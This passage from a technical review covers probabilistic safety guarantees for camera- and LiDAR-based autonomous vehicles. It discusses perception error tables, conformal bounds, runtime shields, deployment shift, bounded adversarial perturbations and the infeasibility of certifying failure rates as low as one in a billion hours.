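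The method divides the distance into cells and computes an exact binomial interval for the detection probability in each one. Each interval covers only the average probability over the images in its cell. To cover every distance in the cell, the method fits a logistic curve, which rises or falls smoothly between 0 and 1, to all the data. It then widens the interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across the cell.

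In the synthetic test, the detection probability falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m. A cell that covers this range needs its interval widened by 24 percentage points at each end, whereas a 1 m cell needs at most 2.5. However, narrower cells contain fewer images, which makes the binomial intervals wider. For a car that started 50 m away at 20 m/s, the computed range of safety probabilities contained the true value at every cell width tested. Without the widening at each end, it did only for very narrow cells.

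They then used the detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator. In 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, they collected 181,000 images for the table. In another 500 runs, with the braking controller and a starting speed of 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability. The ranges computed from the table contained this whole interval at every cell width, even though the braking controller had not been used to collect the table's data. The ranges were wide for large cells. A simpler method that treated the observed detection rates as exact missed the true probability every time.

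The proof assumes that the logistic curve changes at least as much across each cell as the real detection probability does. This assumption may not hold for YOLO11. When Cleaveland and colleagues built the table from the curve's own confidence limits, the results were wrong for narrow cells, which suggests that the curve did not fit the detector well. A smooth curve would also miss a sudden drop in detection probability, such as one caused by a shadow that hides the obstacle at a particular distance.

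The binomial intervals may also be too narrow. If the images were evenly spread over the approach of about 210 m, each run contributed eight or nine successive images to every 5 m cell. The calculation treats the roughly 4,300 images in each cell as independent, but they come from only 500 runs. Using one image per run in each cell would make the intervals about three times as wide.

The table also doesn't show the effect of any condition left out of the cell definitions. The obstacle was always the same red Toyota, so the table contains no information about how well the network detects a grey lorry. When an omitted condition varied in the data, the table gives an average over the mixture recorded. That average may change if the car's headings or speeds in use differ from those in the data, so closed-loop shift can still occur within a cell.

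### Checking the table in a new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine the safety calculation with a test of whether a table built in one environment still holds in another. They compute the intervals in the original environment, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of success that those intervals permit. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that its true table lies inside the old intervals. This probability becomes the confidence in the original safety guarantee.

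The calculation is Bayesian and starts by treating all possible sets of output probabilities for a cell as equally likely. The program updates this distribution with the new data, draws random sets from it, and reports the share that fall inside the intervals as the confidence. Unlike 1 − δ, this confidence depends on the initial assumption, especially in cells with few images.

A team can widen the intervals to make them more likely to contain the new environment's table, but this lowers the guaranteed probability of success, because the model checker then computes the worst case over a larger set of tables.

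Peper and colleagues first simulated a vehicle that moves to a target through a square area of 576 cells, with 200 position estimates per cell. The guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% to 84% across ten starting points. In four new datasets from the original environment, the reported confidence was between 65% and 78%. It was zero in all ten environments where a constant error of at least 2.45 units shifted the position estimates. This was an easy test because the success rate there had already fallen from 100% to 51% or less. The team excluded smaller shifts because it could not determine whether they took the system outside the model.

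The reported confidence is also higher than the theorem supports. It is the median over all cells, but the safety guarantee requires the new table to lie inside the intervals in every cell. If ten cells each satisfy this independently with probability 78%, the probability that all ten do is only 8%. For hundreds of cells, it would be practically zero. The median is still useful as a warning signal.

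The intervals have a similar problem, because the published algorithm divides δ among the outputs of a cell but not among the cells, so the stated 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. The second test, on Mountain Car, had 1,008 cells, 11 outputs and 100 images per cell. Dividing δ among the cells too would raise the upper limit on the probability of an output that never occurred from 5.9% to 12.2%.

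For Mountain Car, the paper reports a 99.91% guarantee of reaching the goal within 200 steps from two starting states. In both, the car is close to the goal and already moving fast towards it. Under the benchmark's standard dynamics, the car would arrive within four steps even at full reverse throttle, so its success does not depend on the camera.

Cell size has a large effect on these guarantees. In the first test, reducing the cell width from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. Larger cells weaken the guarantee because the model uses the vehicle's worst-case position within the cell at every step. The paper does not explain why the 99.98% figure is so much higher than the 69% to 84% for cells of the same size.

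The allowance also has to cover every movement the vehicle could make, but the algorithm calculates movement only from the corners of each cell. In Mountain Car, a neural network chooses the throttle, and it could choose a different action in the middle of a cell than at any corner. All the real runs the team checked stayed within the model, but this does not prove that every run would.

### Blocking actions while the system runs

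A table can also guide the system while it operates. Scarbro and Mangal use one in a shield, a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks it if it may be unsafe. The shield has no access to the true state, so it calculates how probable each state is, given all the perception outputs and actions so far. Because the table contains intervals, the result is a range of probabilities for each state.

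In their worked example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 40% and 60%, and otherwise in state 2. It then receives an output that has a probability of 70% to 90% in state 1 and 20% to 40% in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and the highest is 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it when the required probability β is 50% and blocks it when β is 60%.

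With more states, the exact set of possible probabilities soon becomes too complicated to compute. The shield instead keeps a simpler set that encloses it, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each state's probability. It finds each limit by solving a linear optimization problem. The larger set can cause the shield to block safe actions, but it preserves the guarantee.

The theorem gives a lower bound of β^T on the probability that the system stays safe for T steps. The bound holds with confidence 1 − δ in the table, provided that every action the shield classifies as safe in a known state is safe. For β = 95% and 20 steps, the bound is about 36%. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would require β of about 99.7%, and the highest value in the tests was 95%.

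Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in four domains. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a runway's centre line, with error rates taken from real taxiing data. Obstacle is a grid with cells to avoid, CartPole involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and Refuel is a grid in which the vehicle can also run out of fuel. They compared the interval shield with a faster version that tracks 500 sampled sets of state probabilities, and with a shield that treats the estimated table as exact. The sampled version has no guarantee because it can miss the worst case.

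The table shows the share of 200 runs that failed and the share that got stuck because the shield blocked every action. Each shield's figures are for the value of β that gave the fewest failures.

| Domain | States | Outputs | Interval shield (failed / stuck) | Sampled version (failed / stuck) | Exact-table shield (failed / stuck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 25.5% / 21.5% | 26.5% / 26.5% | 35.5% / 15.5% |
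| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 5.5% / 80.5% | 8.5% / 86% | 16% / 52.5% |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | Too slow to run | 0.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Too slow to run | 0% / 100% | 0% / 84% |

The interval shield reduced failures in the two domains where it could run, but in Obstacle many more runs got stuck. A taxiing aircraft with no permitted action can stop and wait, but a car on a motorway may not be able to do so safely.

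Choosing the best β after seeing the results also favours settings that did well by chance. In TaxiNet, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs at β = 90% but in 34% at the stricter β = 95%, where the exact-table shield failed in 35.5%. Most of the apparent advantage therefore disappears at 95%. When the team chose the true error rates within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible, the interval shield had a clearer advantage at β = 95%, failing in 27% of runs against 37.5% for the exact-table shield.

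A separate TaxiNet test included a conformal shield, which permits an action only if it is safe in every state in a conformal prediction set. At its strictest setting, this shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, compared with 32% and 46% for the interval shield. The conformal shield uses only the latest image, while the interval shield can also use earlier images to rule out some states.

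All these tests ran in the finite models, so they do not show what happens when states in one cell behave differently. The CartPole model has three cells for each of four variables, so each cell covers about 10 degrees of pole angle, and poles at opposite ends of a cell may need different actions. Scarbro and Mangal leave the error from dividing continuous states into cells to other methods. Narrower cells would reduce it, but with ten cells per variable CartPole would have 10,000 states, and the interval shield was already too slow with 82.

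### Errors that persist from one step to the next

The bound of 2% for two wrong outputs in a row came from squaring 1.4%, which is valid only if one wrong output does not make another more likely. Suppose instead that wrong outputs come in pairs, because whatever spoils one image also spoils the next. Each cell can still have an error rate of 1.4%, so the table is still correct. But a pair begins at about 0.7% of steps, and about 50% of runs of 100 steps contain one. The true accident rate could therefore be 25 times the bound.

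The calculation does not require full independence. The model checker allows the probability to take a different value within the interval at every step, and that value may depend on what has happened so far. The bound therefore holds as long as the probability of each output, given the current cell and the whole history of the run, stays within its interval. Errors that cluster slightly may satisfy this condition, but errors caused by low sun do not, because once the sun has blinded the camera, the probability of another error is close to 100% instead of 1.4%.

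Persistent errors can also distort a shield's estimate of the state. Suppose two states are equally likely and the network mistakes each for the other 10% of the time. After three identical outputs, a shield that assumes independent errors assigns a probability of 99.9% to the state they indicate. If the same reflection affects all three images, the second and third add no information, and the correct probability is still 90%.

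The published tests provide little evidence on this problem. Peper and colleagues define the environment as a fresh random draw at each step and added new random noise to every Mountain Car image. Scarbro and Mangal drew each output from the table, so successive errors were independent except through the state. Only the CARLA test of Cleaveland and colleagues used a real detector on successive images of a continuous approach, where errors could persist. Their ranges contained the true crash rate, but wide ranges can contain it even if the independence assumption fails.

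A team can check the assumption by recording whole runs and comparing the error rate after a wrong output with the rate after a correct one. If the rates differ, the team can add the previous output to the state, giving the two cases separate rows in the table. This at least doubles the number of rows, and the rows for images that follow an error collect data slowly because errors are rare. It also accounts for only the previous output, while glare can last for minutes.

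If a condition lasts for a whole run, the team can build a table that excludes it and count every run with that condition as an accident. For example, if low sun affects at most 1% of runs and the table for other conditions gives a bound of 2%, at most 3% of runs end in an accident. The team still needs to count accidents in complete runs of the finished system to cover causes it has not identified.

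## When deployment differs from the calibration data

Freezing the network and the controller before calibration prevents closed-loop shift, but not deployment shift, in which the world itself changes. A car's camera lens may get dirty, winter may come, or the manufacturer may start selling the car in a country with different lane markings.

### How a shift adds to the failure probability

Let P be the distribution of the calibration runs and Q the distribution of the runs in use. The total variation distance τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

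τ = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If a run fails with probability at most ε under P, it fails with probability at most ε + τ under Q.

A second inequality bounds the failure probability in deployment by Bε if no event is more than B times as likely under Q as under P.

Suppose ε = 0.1% and 2% of deployment runs are on snow, which never occurred in the calibration data. If nothing else has changed, τ is 2% and the bound is 2.1%, which is almost exact if the network fails on every snowy run. Collecting ten times as many calibration runs might reduce ε to 0.01%, but the bound would only fall to 2.01%. The ratio does not help, because snow had probability zero during calibration, which makes B infinite.

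The ratio gives a tighter bound when a familiar condition becomes more common. If night drives rise from 5% to 20% of the total and are otherwise unchanged, B is 4 and the failure probability is at most 0.4%. The distance τ is 15%, so the first inequality gives a bound of 15.1%.

Both inequalities must compare whole runs, since a difference of 0.01% at each step can add up to 5% over 500 steps. However, they only need to compare the errors in those runs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the fact that the distance between two sets of scores is at most the distance between the data used to compute them. The guarantee therefore still holds if a new row of billboards changes every image but none of the errors.

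### Why samples cannot certify τ or B

The calibration data come from P alone, so they contain no information about how far Q is from P. Collecting samples from Q as well does not solve the problem. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that for continuous distributions, any distribution-free upper bound on τ with confidence 1 − δ must equal 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any sample size, even if P and Q are identical.

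To see why, imagine drawing a pool of a trillion images from P and another from Q. Picking images at random from each pool gives two new distributions. The pools share no images, so the distance between the new distributions is 1, and a valid method must return 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. But a sample of a few thousand images from either pool almost never contains a repeat, so it looks just like a sample from P or Q itself. The method must therefore return 1 about as often for P and Q. By the same argument, any valid upper bound on B is usually infinite.

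Lower bounds on τ are much easier to find, because the difference in how often any single event occurs gives one. If it rains on 10% of drives in deployment and 2% of calibration drives, τ is at least about 8%, apart from sampling error. A team can therefore prove that a shift has occurred, but a test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none.

Hore and Barber propose adding the same random noise to both distributions before comparing them, and they construct valid upper bounds on the distance between the blurred distributions. For the lane-keeping car, suppose the noise changes each run's largest error by at most 5 cm and this distance is at most 1%. Then at most ε + 1% of new runs have an error above η + 10 cm. However, the comparison needs labelled errors from the new runs, and a team that has those can count the failures directly. Comparing images instead avoids the need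 for labels, but the bounds become weak when the data have many dimensions, unless the images vary in only a few ways.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also says τ is impractical to estimate without knowing the two densities. It uses unlabelled deployment data and measures the shift by how far one distribution has to move to become the other, which requires only samples.

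A check that uses only unlabelled images can still miss a dangerous change. Suppose the camera's bracket slips, so that at offset x the camera records the image it used to record at x + 0.3 m. The controller then steers until the image looks centred, which leaves the car 0.3 m too far to the right. After a few steps the images have the same distribution as before, so the check doesn't detect the slip. If the network's other errors reach 0.35 m, the total error can be 0.65 m, above the 0.6 m tolerance.

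### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can provide a million calibration runs, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. If none of the million runs fails, ε is at most 0.0003% with 95% confidence. If τ between simulation and reality is 2%, the bound for real runs is 2.0003%. A test of 299 real runs without a failure gives a bound of 1%, which is tighter than any number of simulated runs can give unless the team has a good reason to believe that τ is below 1%.

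For images, τ is usually close to 1. If a classifier correctly recognizes 99% of real images and 99% of simulated ones, τ is at least 0.98, apart from sampling error. The distance between the real and simulated errors may be much smaller, but measuring it requires labelled real runs.

A simulator can leave out features of the real world, such as the reflective surfaces that made the LiDAR car crash. These surfaces produced scans that the geometric model never generated, so B was infinite. The walking robot was also less safe in real rooms than in simulated ones, although this may be partly because the real rooms had more chairs.

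Simulated runs are still useful for choosing a controller, finding failures or dividing the state space into regions. None of these uses invalidates a bound computed from fresh real runs.

### Reweighting the calibration runs

If the team knows how the mixture of conditions has changed, it can correct for the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration error by the likelihood ratio w(x), the likelihood of its input x in use divided by its likelihood during calibration. The method also weights the new image's unknown error, which it treats as infinite. The bound η is the smallest value for which the errors above it, including the infinite one, carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight.

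Suppose night drives rise from 5% of drives in calibration to 50% in deployment. Each night error then has a weight of 10 and each daytime error about 0.53. With 1,000 calibration runs, 50 of them at night, and ε = 1%, the bound for a new night drive is the largest calibration error, because the new drive's weight accounts for almost all of the 1%.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage vary more between calibration sets. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 190.

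*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the conditions for the guarantee:

- The team knows the likelihood ratio exactly. In practice it usually has to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.
- The relation between the input and the true value has not changed. The slipped bracket violates this condition, and since the images look the same, all the weights would be 1.
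- Every input that can occur in use could also have occurred during calibration. No weight can make up for snow that is missing from the data.

For gradual changes, such as a lens that gets dirtier every day, a team can give recent runs more weight without knowing any likelihood ratio. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage that remains. In the form given by *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the failure probability is at most

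ε + Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight that run i receives, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data in their true order and the data with run i and the new run swapped. The team must fix the weights in advance.

Suppose a car makes one calibration run a day and dᵢ grows by 0.01 percentage points for each day of age. With 1,000 equally weighted runs and ε = 1%, the weighted sum of the dᵢ is about 5%, so the failure probability is at most 6%. Using only the latest 100 runs reduces the sum to about 0.5% and the bound to 1.5%, but η is then the largest of 100 errors instead of the tenth-largest of 1,000. The team still has to assume a rate of change, and it cannot certify that rate, just as it cannot certify τ.

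*Neural Barriers* (2026) uses weighted conformal prediction for a controller that updates its dynamics model while it runs. The target coverage was only 60%, and average coverage was about that level or higher. However, coverage was too low at the start of the experiment, which is dangerous for a vehicle that starts close to an obstacle. The paper suggests training the first model on enough data to address this.

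### Bounds for every distribution within a chosen distance

A team can avoid estimating the new distribution by assuming that it lies within some distance of the old one and preparing for the worst case. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% under any shift of up to 0.5% in total variation, the team computes a conformal bound for ε = 0.5%. This needs at least 199 runs, compared with 99 when there is no shift. If the allowed shift is 1% or more, the bound is infinite.

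Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, a family of distances that average some function of the likelihood ratio. Their prediction sets have almost exactly the required coverage for every distribution within the chosen distance. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) states that this approach assumes the divergence is at most a given number ρ. One cannot determine ρ from the calibration data.

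Other distances can separate small changes in every run from large changes in a few. Suppose wear adds at most 0.05 m to each run's largest error, and at most 0.5% of runs change arbitrarily. For a 1% guarantee, the team computes the bound for 0.5% and adds 0.05 m. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance of this kind for a vehicle that must predict the paths of other road users.

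Generating calibration data for the current conditions also reduces the shift that the bound must cover. This method requires the vehicle to observe a quantity that describes those conditions, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model, trained on data from a range of conditions, produces synthetic calibration runs for the observed value, and the robust bound covers the remaining difference between those runs and reality. In a crowd simulator, this led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on fixed data. The allowance for the remaining difference was necessary even when the synthetic runs were close to the real ones. The guarantee now also assumes that the observed quantity captures the changes that matter and that the remaining difference is within the chosen distance.

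#### An allowance that depends on the controller

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) accounts for some controllers being more sensitive to a shift than others. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the average loss of a controller drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the training data. The bound grows with the difference between this distribution and one chosen before seeing the data.

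Herceg and Antunes measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a controller's loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the disturbances, a shift of up to ρ can raise its average loss by at most ρL. With confidence 1 − δ, the average loss in use is therefore at most

average loss on N training runs + ρL + √(2σ²(D + ln(N/δ)) / (N − 1)).

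D measures how far the fitted distribution of controllers is from the original one, and σ bounds how much the loss varies between runs. L, σ² and both losses are averages over the fitted distribution. Because L depends on the controller, minimizing this bound favours controllers that react less to disturbances.

Herceg and Antunes tested the method on a simulated linear system with two state variables, over ten time steps. After a shift in the disturbances, the bound without the term ρL was too low for every training-set size, while the bound with ρ = 0.08 held. The disturbances had 22 entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, so this ρ allows every entry to shift by 0.017 at once. However, Herceg and Antunes chose a test shift within ρ, so the experiment provides no evidence about how large a real shift would be.

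The bound is also less useful for safety than for performance, because it limits the average loss. If the bound is a tenth of the smallest loss that an unsafe run could have, Markov's inequality shows only that at most 10% of runs are unsafe. A small Wasserstein shift can cause many failures, for example by moving errors from 0.599 m to 0.601 m when the safety limit is 0.6 m. The controller in the linear version receives the true state, so a team would have to extend the method to cover perception errors. The formulas for σ assume that disturbances are Gaussian or have a known maximum.

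### Adjusting the bound while the system runs

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no limit on the shift. Their method observes its own misses and adjusts. At step t it uses the conformal bound for a working failure rate a_t, computed from recent errors. It then updates the rate:

a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(ε − m_t),

where m_t is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if not, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which usually widens the next bound. A step without a miss raises the rate slightly.

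The proof does not involve probability. When a_t is below 0, the bound is infinite, so no miss can occur and the rate rises again. When it is above 1, every step counts as a miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates gives the number of misses in T steps:

εT + (a₁ − a_{T+1}) / γ.

The second term stays bounded as T grows, so the share of misses approaches ε for any sequence of errors. If ε and a₁ are both 1% and γ is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, 500 steps can produce at most 8 misses, compared with a target of 5.

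This result relies on the infinite bounds. An infinite bound is never wrong, but no controller can act on it, and the lane-keeping car can tolerate at most 0.6 m of error. If the controller caps the bound at 0.6 m, the theorem no longer applies, and errors above 0.6 m can continue as long as their cause lasts.

An accident can still happen when the average miss rate meets its target. Suppose the target is 10% and a steady wind pushes the car 0.2 m to the left at every step. With perfect perception, the car stays 0.4 m left of the middle. Now suppose that in a run of 20 steps, perception is perfect except for two errors of −1.0 m. Both exceed the current bound, so the miss rate is exactly 10%.

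| Steps with an error of −1.0 m | Offset after the first error | Offset after the second error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.90 m | 0.90 m | Safe |
| 19 and 20 | 0.90 m | 1.15 m | Outside the lane |

The car has time to return to 0.4 m when the errors are ten steps apart, but it leaves the lane when they are consecutive. With γ = 0.005, the first miss lowers the working rate by only 0.45 percentage points, so the bound hardly changes before the second. If the working rate starts at 10%, up to 23 misses can occur in a row before the bound becomes infinite.

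A quiet period makes long clusters of misses more likely, because the method keeps tightening the bound until misses occur at the target rate. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods because a guarantee about the average over time does not ensure safety at each moment. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the method to safety filters with the same theorem, which guarantees only that the average miss rate converges to the target.

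The method also needs the true value after every step. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility, which investors can calculate a day later. The method's coverage, averaged over windows of 500 trading days, stayed near 90%, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed bound failed. The true value is also available for forecasts of a pedestrian's path, because the car's sensors soon record where the pedestrian went. But a car that uses a camera to find its own position usually has no second source for the true value, such as an accurate satellite receiver.

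#### Reacting to severity and starting cautiously

In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) object that the standard update treats a near miss and a catastrophe alike. They replace m_t with m_t(1 + βc), where c is the severity of the safety-constraint violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 10, γ = 0.005 and a target of 10%, the worst violation lowers the working rate by 5.45 percentage points instead of 0.45. Their theorems bound both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost. The larger adjustment comes only after a violation, so it can limit further damage but cannot prevent the first accident.

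*When World Models Lie* (2026) starts with the widest bound, while data are scarce, and lowers it as errors come in. In one case study, this triggered a safety fallback early enough to avoid a collision. A maximum bound, calibrated on whole runs, keeps the adaptive bound finite. The theorem then limits, with high probability, the share of steps where the error exceeds the bound. It assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, so it does not cover deployment shift. The limit also includes a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a 10% target, a step size of 0.005 and 500 steps, that term adds 36 percentage points.

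### Handing over to a fallback

A car can also stop relying on its camera when the images look unfamiliar. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen et al., 2026) describes a safety filter with three parts: a fallback controller that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for intervening. In the paper's theorem, the system stays safe if it starts in a set of states that the fallback never lets it leave and the filter replaces every action that fails the check. This theorem's monitor evaluates the true state, but a monitor for unfamiliar images has only the images.

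The fallback also works only if the car is close enough to the middle of the lane when the alarm sounds. Suppose the car responds by stopping without using its camera, while disturbances can move it 0.2 m per step. With perception errors of up to 0.35 m, it may already be 0.75 m from the middle. It then has to stop within one step, because after two it could be 1.15 m away. If the unfamiliar image affects the steering before the monitor reacts, even stopping within one step may be too late.

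Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold. If the monitor scores each image for unfamiliarity, setting the threshold at the tenth-largest score among 1,000 familiar images produces false alarms on about 1% of new familiar images. This does not limit missed alarms, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar images.

Suppose that 2% of runs are unfamiliar, that the monitor misses 5% of them, and that the fallback fails 1% of the time when the car uses it. If ε is 0.1% and false alarms occur in 1% of familiar runs, the probability of an unsafe run is at most

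0.1% + 1% × 1% + 2% × (5% + 1%) = 0.23%,

compared with 2.1% without the monitor. But the calibration data support only the 0.1% and the false-alarm rate. The other figures depend on which unfamiliar conditions occur, and the team would need a representative sample of those conditions to estimate them. With the slipped bracket, any monitor that relies on images alone would miss every affected run.

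*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) monitors future safety instead of familiarity. Its networks use recent images to predict the probability that a vehicle will still be safe several steps later, and conformal calibration bounds the error of that probability. When conditions change, the method adjusts the safety evaluator, without labels, to make its predictions on the new images more certain. In tests that included small physical racing cars, this kept accuracy high and greatly reduced false positives. But the method can also become more certain of a wrong answer. Peper and colleagues' check of a probability table avoids this risk by using labelled runs from the new environment, but it takes longer.

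### A margin that grows with uncertainty

A less drastic response to unfamiliar images is to keep driving with a larger safety margin. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) extends the barrier controller of Dean, Taylor and colleagues, which assumed a fixed error bound. The new margin depends on a score U(y) that estimates how uncertain the network is about the current image or scan y.

They compute it in three steps. First, they calculate U for a calibration set from the same distribution as the training data and remove every sample whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. Next, for each estimated quantity j, they find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty among the remaining samples:

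φ_j = max |error_j| / U(y).

During operation, the margin is the length of the vector φ multiplied by U(y). If the uncertainty doubles, so does the assumed error.

The experiments used two uncertainty scores. The ensemble method trains five networks from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs disagree. SCOD uses a single network and compares its sensitivity at the new input with a stored summary of its sensitivity on the training data. The ensemble score rose more on unfamiliar scans, often tenfold or more, while the average SCOD score rose about 2.5 times.

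In the first test, a simulated one-tenth-scale car had to pass an obstacle using 1,080 LiDAR readings. The network was trained only on circles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m. The new obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2.0 m. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Controller | Obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier without a margin | Familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% |
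| Barrier without a margin | Unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | Unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | Unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera. The network had learned from clear scenes with a sphere, and the new scenes showed a cube in conditions like dense fog. Without a margin, the robot collided in 2 of 100 trials with familiar scenes and 97 of 100 with unfamiliar ones. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it never collided. If the trials were independent, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most about 3% for the robot and 0.30% for the car. These bounds apply only to the obstacles and conditions in the tests.

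#### What the barrier theorem covers

ATOM-CBF uses the safety theorem of Dean, Taylor and colleagues, which requires the safety margin to cover the error, but there is no proof that its margin does so on unfamiliar inputs. Yun and Azizan state that conformal guarantees fail on such inputs and describe their own results as empirical. Safety therefore depends on whether the uncertainty score rises enough when an input is unfamiliar.

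In the test with the car, it did not rise far enough for the theorem to apply. With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle was within its computed interval at only 21% of time steps, and the true heading was within its interval at 54%. The error therefore probably exceeded the margin most of the time, yet no run ended in a collision. As in earlier experiments, most errors beyond the margin did no harm.

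SCOD recognized unfamiliar scans well, scoring a random unfamiliar scan above a random familiar one 96% of the time. So a detector can work well even when the margin derived from it is too small. Detection was easier here than it would be for a subtle change, because the obstacles were very different from those in training.

The first calibration step weakens the margin even for familiar inputs. For the SCOD version, Yun and Azizan removed about 15% of the car's 40,000 calibration scans, including some on which the network was confident but wrong, because a few such scans would make φ very large. When they kept nearly all the scans, the ratio for distance more than doubled, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%, and the car got stuck in the other runs. The 96.1% success rate therefore depends on excluding the cases in which the uncertainty score was most misleading.

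The implementation also lets the controller violate the barrier condition, at a high penalty, when no action satisfies it. The controller was given the obstacle's size, and Yun and Azizan have not yet tested the method on a real vehicle.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

With 1,000 calibration errors, the error on a new random image is the largest of all with probability 1/1,001. An attacker, unlike a change in the weather, can make this almost certain by searching for images that fool the network. The new image is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. If the attacker can turn a one-in-a-million failure into a certainty, B is a million and τ is almost 1.

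Conformal prediction can still bound the perception error when an attacker alters the image by at most r in some norm, such as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The original image must come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The team scores each calibration image by the largest error that any permitted change could cause. The new image's worst-case score is exchangeable with these scores, so the conformal bound covers the error from any change within the limit.

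Finding the worst change exactly is difficult for a large network. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers scores averaged over many noisy copies of an image, because a small change to the image has a limited effect on such an average. It also links this approach to the method of Cauchois and colleagues. A limited attack moves the distribution of noisy copies by at most a certain f-divergence, and this limit can be calculated from r instead of guessed. The resulting bound may be looser than one computed directly from the permitted changes.

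The limit r excludes many practical attacks. In a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a norm of 0.11. A sticker that turns four black pixels white gives a norm of 2, about 18 times as large. Making r large enough to include stickers would usually make the bound too wide for any controller to use, since the digit classifier's limits were wide even at 0.01 per pixel.

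An attacker can also choose the starting image, for example by waiting for low sun before painting a false lane marking. The guarantee does not cover this, because it assumes the starting image is drawn at random. A bound for single images also does not cover an attack on a whole run. To cover such an attack, the score would have to include the worst permitted change at every state the car could reach.

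## Very small failure probabilities and the demands of certification

Even without an attacker or a change in the weather, calibration data cannot support a claimed failure probability much smaller than one divided by the number of runs. Most experiments so far have used target failure probabilities of 5% to 15% per run. Certification rules for large passenger aircraft allow a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur only about once in a billion flight hours.

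### A billion hours

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is exp(−λt). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives the zero-failure rule in terms of hours. After t hours without a failure, λ is at most ln(1/δ)/t with confidence 1 − δ, or about 3/t at 95% confidence.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running continuously | 1,000 vehicles running continuously |
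|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A better inequality cannot shorten these times, because the zero-failure rule is already exact.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

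They also examined reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of a repaired program from the failures that led to the repairs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before. A team that retrains its network after every failure faces the same problem.

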